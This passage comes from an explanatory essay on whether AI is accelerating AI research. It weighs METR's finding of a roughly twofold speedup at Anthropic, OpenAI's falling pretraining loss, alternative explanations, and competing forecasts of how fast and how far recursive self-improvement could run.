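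The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After also considering other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

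The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible reasons for that lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

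Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Unreleased internal models make that argument hard to maintain. But *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fitted quite well. On this reading, less of the past year's extra gain would repeat in the next year, because the steeper slope would keep adding to progress but the jump would not.

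The cause of the speedup is harder to establish. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is now 1.9 times as fast as it was, AI assistance would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9.

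METR also saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would keep progress from accelerating further over the next twelve months. This finding is the most relevant to whether progress will level off, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific bottlenecks, along with what METR calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

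METR's conclusions deserve weight because it had unusual access and could disclose where the redactions mattered. But the public evidence for the 80% figure and for the absence of bottlenecks is mostly METR's word. Twelve months is also a short time, and a loop that would level off after several more rounds could show no sign of slowing in that period.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic estimated that the speedup from AI was substantial but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe,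 but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

Data from OpenAI give some reason for caution. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) discusses a report that OpenAI published in November on its own research. Researchers' use of AI had grown about tenfold since July, measured in tokens (the words and pieces of words that models read and write). Code per contributor had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had nearly levelled out. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have had a large effect at OpenAI too.

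We would expect a flat number of experiments if compute were the bottleneck, as in the example of a company that can test only 100 ideas a week. But research could still have sped up. AI may be helping researchers choose better experiments or run larger ones, and neither would raise the count.

### OpenAI's loss data

On November 22, OpenAI released figures for its pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and it produces a "base model" that predicts text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts text that it hasn't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that most other AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining, so loss is central to understanding progress. Pachocki published the figures partly so that developers could agree on shared limits.

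The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, and the model with the mathematics results gave it about 47%.

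*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR's analysis of the data, fits two straight lines to the series. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

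This is surprising because under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by less than the last. It also shows that an apparent plateau can be temporary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the curve hardly moved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Anyone who had seen only this curve in late 2025 could reasonably have concluded that pretraining had levelled off. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the new data as confirmation that it hasn't.

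But AI progress as a whole didn't become seven times as fast. The ratio is large partly because the earlier slope was close to zero. OpenAI's models also improved a great deal during those years by learning to reason at length before answering, which loss doesn't measure. And no one knows how to translate a given loss into abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

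The early part of the curve may also be too flat. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The new one has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI didn't correct for this, the figures understate progress up to 2025 and exaggerate the break. Ord has worried that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 couldn't by itself explain a steep fall that began two years later.

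On December 4, Anthropic published its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't measure what models learn afterwards through reinforcement learning. The two companies' numbers aren't directly comparable, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the test data.

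If base models suddenly began improving so much faster, capability indexes such as ECI should have turned upwards at about the same time, but they didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation that METR offered on December 5. Models differ in how much their answers improve when they write more output tokens before answering.

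Suppose models gained a lot from longer reasoning in 2024 and 2025 while their base models stood still, and that in 2026 the base models began improving quickly while the gains from longer reasoning shrank. An index that tests finished models could rise at a steady rate throughout, hiding the change in the source of improvement. METR presents its explanation as a hypothesis, in a note that has had less review than its usual reports. If the hypothesis is right, neither loss nor ECI alone can show how quickly the loop is strengthening.

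### One speedup or several

Progress in AI capabilities had sped up once before, when models learned to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared four measures: ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, Epoch fitted eight curves to the early data and checked how well they predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that becomes infinite at a definite date.

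Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best overall fit was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. But for each measure, several curves that keep getting steeper fit nearly as well. So the data through April couldn't show whether the pace had changed once or was increasing continuously.

Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate. The test allows models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused on training models for those conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. Progress did accelerate on three measures, which consist largely of programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as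 much.

Even in programming, work that passes an automatic check isn't always useful. METR's *Notes* include a March finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's tests. In August, METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped them up. Discoveries are better evidence than test scores because they are valuable in themselves. But the number of discoveries can rise because more people are looking, or because AI finds many minor results, without the loop getting any stronger.

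nostalgebraist (2024) suggests a different explanation for what METR saw at Anthropic, in a comment posted after METR's report on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page begun in 2024. The industry's pace doubled in 2024 because OpenAI, which then led the field, doubled its pace. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace doubled too. So each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, and the industry hasn't sped up twice. Perhaps Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough.

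This is the most serious alternative to feedback from AI, and METR partly agrees with it. METR thinks other factors also contributed in late 2025, but that AI has since become the main reason for the faster pace. For that to be true, the other factors must have faded as AI's contribution grew, while the slope stayed roughly constant. That is possible, but a single cause would be simpler. The redacted material may include good evidence for METR's view.

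A one-time gain from reinforcement learning should eventually run out. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, the company can increase that amount 50-fold by raising the share to half. It can't repeat that increase, so afterwards the compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, predicted for this reason that progress would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

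OpenAI's falling loss needs a separate explanation, and gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests a backlog of delayed scaling. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Then, in about March 2026, it produced a model nicknamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then use the large supply of chips it had built up to train a few larger models in quick succession. Outside estimates are that the largest training runs take three to four months, which fits the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2.

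gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but calls it the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. It does match the timing well, and ordinary human research would be enough to account for it. It also explains the flat years before the break, which feedback from AI doesn't.

Anthropic's jump at Mythos might also have come from a larger model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models above Opus. If Anthropic had temporarily put more compute into training than its trend implied, progress would slow with later models, though perhaps to a pace still faster than before. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against this explanation for the whole year's progress, but it doesn't rule out a jump from one unusually large model.

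| Explanation | What should happen next |
|---|---|
| One-time gain from reinforcement learning | Scores keep rising in a straight line at the new pace, then more slowly once reinforcement learning uses a large share of compute |
| Backlog of research and unused chips | OpenAI's loss falls steeply until both run out, then at something closer to the old rate |
| An unusually large model | One jump, then a slower pace, though perhaps still faster than before |
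| Feedback from AI research | The pace keeps rising as models improve, without faster growth in compute |

Several of these could be true at once. A second acceleration at Anthropic, without a new method or a surge in compute, would be much better evidence of feedback than the first. A slowdown in 2027 would suggest that the gains of 2026 were largely one-offs, but it wouldn't show that AI had stopped helping.

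### Early automation and runaway are different conclusions

If METR is right that AI is the main reason for the faster pace, its report supports two conclusions, according to Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026). Davidson considers it strong evidence that AI will take over all AI research sooner than he thought, and moderate evidence that progress is more likely to keep accelerating once it has.

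The case for earlier automation is that AI already speeds up research more than Davidson had realised and is also improving faster, so less progress remains before full automation and that progress will take less time. Other specialists had also expected a smaller speedup. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

A runaway requires more than a fast pace. As Burtsev's model showed, even feedback well below the threshold makes progress faster. To judge whether the feedback could sustain acceleration with a fixed stock of chips, Davidson divides it into three stages:

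1. Higher capability supplies more research labour.
2. More labour produces more total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces higher capability.

METR's report is most informative about the first stage, because it implies a very large increase in labour. Cotra (2026) works out the size of that increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report.

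AI capability grows through more training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half of the progress and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

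Software progress in turn depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of labour, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, researchers need still more labour to keep it going. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

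A tenfold boost is well above the only estimate based on the amount of code. Kwa (2026) argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, an eightfold rise in code per person at Anthropic implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Cotra's figure also depends on the assumption that AI caused most of the speedup, so it isn't independent evidence of that.

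Davidson observes that the labour supply rose much faster than he would have expected from two years of progress on ECI, so he now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to. But the boost may still be too small. By dprkay's figures, Anthropic's scores have lately been rising by about 29 points a year. Even if the whole tenfold boost had arrived within one year, each point would have added only about 8% to research labour (1.083^29 ≈ 10).

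Under Cunningham and colleagues' rough test, the loop sustains itself only if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort when r is 1, or about 8% when r is 1.89. The tenfold boost would fall short in the first case and come very close in the second. If experiments matter as much as labour, each point adds only about 4% to effort, too little in both cases. This calculation assumes that Anthropic's index and Epoch's have the same scale, and the latest points may have added more than the average. Even so, it shows how AI could make researchers ten times as productive without starting runaway self-improvement.

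Davidson changes his mind only slightly about the second stage. Progress sped up even though training compute didn't grow any faster, which counts against the most extreme view of bottlenecks, that extra labour barely helps without extra compute. In the earlier example with σ at 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour could only double research effort. That is hard to reconcile with software improving 2.5 times as fast, unless AI also made the experiments more informative. But the data don't test whether a milder bottleneck would limit research to several times today's speed.

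They also don't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. Anthropic's training compute grew throughout the year, so some of its gains may have come from algorithms that help only at larger scale.

The third stage depends on why progress sped up in late 2025. If it sped up partly because improvements had become easier to find, each unit of research effort must have achieved more than before. Davidson points out that the less someone credits AI for the acceleration, the more they should conclude that research itself has become more productive, unless hiring or experimental compute also surged. Either way, at least one stage of the feedback looks stronger than it did.

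That argument is sound for the past year, but a year of easier progress doesn't show that the returns will stay high. If nostalgebraist is right, researchers were getting gains from one new method, and r could fall again when those gains run out. No published estimate of r is precise enough to detect such a change.

Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but isn't overwhelming, and that the outcome "could still go either way". He is less confident of a runaway than the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast. In Cotra's simple extrapolation, the acceleration compounds and leads to superintelligence within a year, which shows how much depends on Davidson's second conclusion.

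### Newman's four warning signs

Alongside the argument for levelling off, Newman listed four things to watch: whether AI improves faster than spending on it grows, how demanding AI's work in AI research is, how much AI depends on human data, and how much it costs to run.

The best evidence on spending is METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled while its training compute grew no faster than before. Anthropic is getting more progress from each increase in training compute. If Newman's argument is right, the opposite should happen in a loop close to its limit. But total spending also includes AI research labour, and the tenfold growth in OpenAI's token use shows how quickly that cost can rise. Neither company has published its progress per dollar of total spending.

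AI now does much more demanding work than in 2023, when Newman thought coding assistants could take over little of AI research. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, where even the engineer isn't sure what a solution would look like. That was up 50 percentage points in six months. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting in about two hours, which would normally have taken two or three days.

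The 76% figure is imperfect because another copy of Claude decides which sessions count as successes, and the mix of tasks changes over time. People at Anthropic also still choose most of the goals. The company thinks this matters less than it seems, since most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while major new ideas such as the Transformer arrive years apart. If that is right, AI could sustain a good deal of acceleration without good judgement about what to study, though someone would still need to notice when a whole approach was reaching its limits.

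AI's dependence on human data has changed less. Pachocki says AI still gets its intelligence mainly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods draw on what it learned there. Much of that data is human writing, so even reinforcement learning starts from a model that learned from people. The recent fall in OpenAI's loss suggests that if human data does impose a ceiling, pretraining hadn't reached it by November 2026.

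Each new model might achieve more only by using far more compute per task. A fixed stock of chips would then support fewer and fewer AI researchers, and the gain in quality might not make up for the loss in numbers. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that greater compute per task isn't the main source of recent gains. A reader of that post proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it does, each hour of human work that AI replaces costs more than the last, and task length would overstate how much research labour the loop has gained.

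## Forecasts of how fast and how far the loop would run

Forecasting the loop requires estimates of how strong the feedback is, how much scarce compute slows it, and how far away any ceiling is. Forecasters have much the same evidence about all three, but their conclusions range from an intelligence explosion in 2027 to full automation in about 2040.

### A runaway that ends

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (2023). Davidson's model divides AI research into many tasks and estimates the increase in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) AI needs to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. In the model, research speeds up as AI takes over more tasks. With Davidson's own settings, the model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040. Chips and algorithms have since improved faster than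 he expected, and with newer data the same model predicts dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

Davidson gave a 65% chance that software would go through a temporary period of ever-faster doublings. The forecast therefore included both a runaway and a levelling off. The practical consequences depend on how far above human level the process stops, since a runaway could end after two doublings or after forty.

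*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* tries to answer that. Davidson and Houlden start from the moment when AI can do all AI research, keep the stock of chips fixed, and draw three inputs at random many times over:

- The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves once AI does the research. Their range is 2 to 32 times.
- The returns to research, r, are the estimate of 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) given earlier.
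- The distance to the limits of software is between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude of efficiency.

They measure the result in years of progress at the recent rate, counting gains from both chips and software. One such year is roughly a tenfold gain in effective compute. They estimate that the explosion would probably (about 60%) fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, but give only about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time.

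A worked example shows how a runaway can turn into levelling off. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year under human researchers, and AI initially makes it improve eight times as fast. Suppose also that researchers don't duplicate one another's work, that the limit on efficiency is ten orders of magnitude away, and that r starts at 1.2 and falls linearly to zero over the doublings needed to reach that limit. Then r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, when software is about 46 times as efficient as at the start. Progress peaks there, only 40% faster than when AI took over. After eight months and a 1,400-fold gain, progress has slowed to the speed it had when AI took over. The halfway point, a 100,000-fold gain, takes nearly two years, and by then software is improving only about a third faster than under human researchers.

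The acceleration in this example is mild and brief, and most of the early progress comes from the initial speed-up. Even so, the system would end up much more than mildly superhuman, provided that greater efficiency keeps producing greater capability. Forethought equates a thousandfold gain in effective compute with the advance from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so a limit 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away leaves room for two to five such advances beyond AI that can already replace every researcher.

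The distance to the limit is also the least certain of the three inputs. Davidson interviewed people about how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, then had others review their guesses. When readers questioned the result, Davidson called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the range should be much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. The range should presumably extend further down too, since guesses about designs nobody has built could also be too high.

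### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project published its own model in December 2025. The model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. Once AI writes all the code, the supply of compute for experiments limits research. Writing code faster then helps little, but better taste gets more out of each experiment.

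The model has several milestones, of which three matter most here:

- An automated coder can replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher also matches the taste of the best human researcher, which puts it just below mildly superhuman AI.
- Superintelligence surpasses the best humans by twice as much as they surpass the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Chalmers's AI++ would be well beyond it.

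Whether better taste alone can sustain acceleration depends on how quickly AI's taste improves and how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the median settings it can't, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, though, each doubling is faster than the last, and in 17% the doublings speed up at least as sharply as in the group's earlier AI 2027 model, where each took about 70% as long as the one before. The first five doublings together would take 7.4 times as long as the first alone in the median case, and 2.8 times as long with the AI 2027 figure.

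A loop that slows down in this sense can still reach superintelligence, because the full model also includes growing compute. With the settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, the step from automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of the simulations and less than three years in 43%. In the rest, it takes longer or doesn't happen at all. In the slowest cases, the loop slows so much that the company needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

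Lifland's own probabilities are 30% for less than a year and 60% for less than three years. He expects faster progress than the model predicts because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds chips and automates the wider economy. Companies with vast amounts of AI labour could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. He adjusts the slow cases most, so he expects many of the stalls to be temporary.

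The December model forecast much slower progress than its predecessor, partly because the forecasters corrected a mistake. The AI 2027 timelines model had implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, so AI that doubled the speed of research would permanently double the growth rate of efficiency. Accounting for diminishing returns, and expecting less help from AI before it could automate coding, delayed the forecast date of automated coding by about two years. Including experiment compute as an input delayed it by about another year. Sceptics such as Newman and Thorstad had raised these objections, and including them changed the forecast a good deal without ruling out a runaway.

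The estimate of how fast AI's taste improves is indirect, based on how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other measures. The TasteVal results described earlier are more direct evidence, but they fit a fast loop on one measure and a slow loop on the other. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, thought the model was the best available but trusted its forecasts of the explosion itself less than its dates. He expected disputes about how to model the explosion to matter more than new evidence about the inputs.

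### A year of changing dates

In December 2025, Kokotajlo thought AI progress would more likely than not slow down within a year or two, as companies ran out of cheap ways to scale up reinforcement learning. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that coding agents instead improved faster than the group had expected. In it, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He now estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one year.

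Such changes show how much the dates depend on judgement. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures model for depending too heavily on the time horizon. Changing one of that model's 33 parameters, which describes whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research around 2032.

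The forecasters acknowledged the problem in August, writing in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. They added two other ways of estimating the date, one from AI companies' revenue and one from how much AI speeds up the companies' programmers, and preferred the second.

METR's report on Anthropic then changed their forecast sharply. Before it came out, Kokotajlo was the most bullish of the group, with a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on November 10, all the forecasters expected one to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They calculated that, if METR is right, the speedup of research from AI is five months ahead of the AI 2027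 scenario.

Their earlier scenario has been too fast on other measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75% in July as more data came in. That is a respectable record for such an aggressive forecast, but it covers the years before full automation, so we can't use it to judge whether the model is right about what happens afterwards.

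Naam (2026) raises a different objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Data from inside OpenAI and Google suggest that the tasks AI can complete are much shorter in real work than in benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The AI 2027 scenario's horizons are more than 110 times as long as either. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

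This is a good reason to distrust dates based on the time horizon alone. It is a weaker objection to the November forecast, which relies on METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models. But METR measured progress mainly on well-specified tasks, and the gap Naam describes would matter most in messy research.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra also starts from METR's report, and comes to an even more dramatic result. If the acceleration compounds, superintelligence arrives within a year.

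Cotra calls this extrapolation naive. It depends on METR's estimate of AI's contribution, and Cotra says the tenfold boost to researchers' productivity could be substantially too high or too low. But Cotra believes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is twice the best sustained rate of progress before AI contributed much.

The main reason to doubt the extrapolation is that, by Cotra's own arithmetic, AI has to help more and more just to maintain the new pace. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, with compute growing 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, allow a rough estimate of how much more. If labour and compute matter equally, total research effort used to grow about 2.9-fold a year. To keep software progress at two and a half times its old speed, effort would have to grow by 2.9 to the power of 2.5, or about 14.5-fold a year. If compute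 and staff kept growing as before, AI would have to multiply each researcher's productivity by 25 every year.

If labour matters twice as much as compute, the requirement falls to about ninefold. A boost that grew from almost nothing to tenfold within a year would then be just enough to hold the new pace, though it would be too little if labour and compute mattered equally. For the acceleration to compound, AI's help has to grow faster than the requirement for several rounds. That could happen, because better models may add more than earlier ones did, but a single doubling of the pace isn't enough to conclude that it will.

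### Patel's change of mind

Early in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November 13, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He now expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it is plausible as early as 2027.

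AI's progress in mathematics did much to persuade Patel. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model.

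He gives the Transformer as an example. Before the 2017 paper that introduced the design, researchers had identified attention, its central mechanism, as a way to handle long sequences. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. A tireless system that knows the whole literature might find such combinations of known ideas sooner. But this example is chosen with hindsight. The system would also have to test many combinations that fail, and each test uses compute.

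*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses Cindy Wu's argument, among others, that most of the work lies in turning a vague goal into a measure that AI can't game. Patel suggests several measures, including loss on unseen text and how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He also cites a study he commissioned with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, which compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers can do that work without expertise in other fields, so AI might do it too.

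This weakens the argument that a shortage of human data will stop the loop, but the study covers only public datasets, and companies' private data may have improved in other ways. Wu's objection still applies to abilities that no existing measure captures.

Patel expects AI research by AI to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which are about six years apart. Davidson and Houlden's probabilities for fitting three and ten years of progress into one imply that the chance of at least six years is somewhere between 20% and 60%. Under their model, Patel's forecast is therefore quite plausible but far from certain.

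### Erdil and Kokotajlo

Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, is more doubtful. In a discussion with Kokotajlo published on November 27, Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

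Erdil traces most of the disagreement to the software loop. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give a high probability to a runaway that continues for many orders of magnitude on fixed compute and a roughly fixed amount of real data. His earlier estimates with Besiroglu and Ho varied by field, with r below the threshold for chess software and above it for computer vision.

Kokotajlo thinks AI is slightly more likely than not to take over all AI research in 2027. After that, he expects progress to accelerate a lot and AI's remaining weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil also expects major advances in 2027, with AI able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

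Erdil is less sceptical than he first appears. He gives a 10–20% chance of a runaway in the next three years, and his example of a runaway is ten years of progress in six months. Davidson and Houlden give only about a 20% chance to ten years of progress in a whole year, and they assume that AI has already taken over all the research. Erdil's figure also has to allow for the chance that AI doesn't take over the research in time.

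### The assumptions side by side

| Forecast | Returns | Bottlenecks | Ceiling | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | r starts near 1.2 and falls | Fixed stock of chips | 6–16 orders of magnitude away | About 60% for over three years of progress in one, 20% for over ten |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | Taste alone is too weak in the median case | Compute for experiments | Limits of intelligence, usually too distant to matter much | 26% for coder to superintelligence in under a year, 43% in under three |
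| Cotra, extrapolation | The recent acceleration compounds | Experiments matter as much as labour | None included | Superintelligence within a year |
| Patel | Six years of progress in one | Mostly avoidable, because researchers can measure progress | Above the best experts in every field | Superintelligence by 2030 |
| Erdil | Too little evidence for a long runaway | Fixed compute and real data | Loop may fizzle out early | About 20% for an explosion before 2029, full automation around 2040 |

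Estimates of r come from years in which compute was growing, so they may be less reliable for a loop with fixed chips. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) considers algorithms that help more at larger scale. If companies measure such an algorithm's benefit years later, in a large run, they will credit it with gains that also required more chips. If they measure it soon after finding it, at the scale they then use, their figures leave out most of those later gains. Davidson guesses that companies measure progress every few months, and concludes that the problem weakens the case for a runaway only slightly. He asks companies to publish their data, which could confirm this.

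None of these forecasts derives a ceiling just above the human level from evidence. When progress stalls there in the AI Futures model, it does so for lack of compute and can resume as the supply grows. Davidson and Houlden's model could produce a lasting stop at that level only if software were already close to its limit when AI took over the research, but their range for how much software could still improve starts at a millionfold. That range largely determines how far their loop can go.
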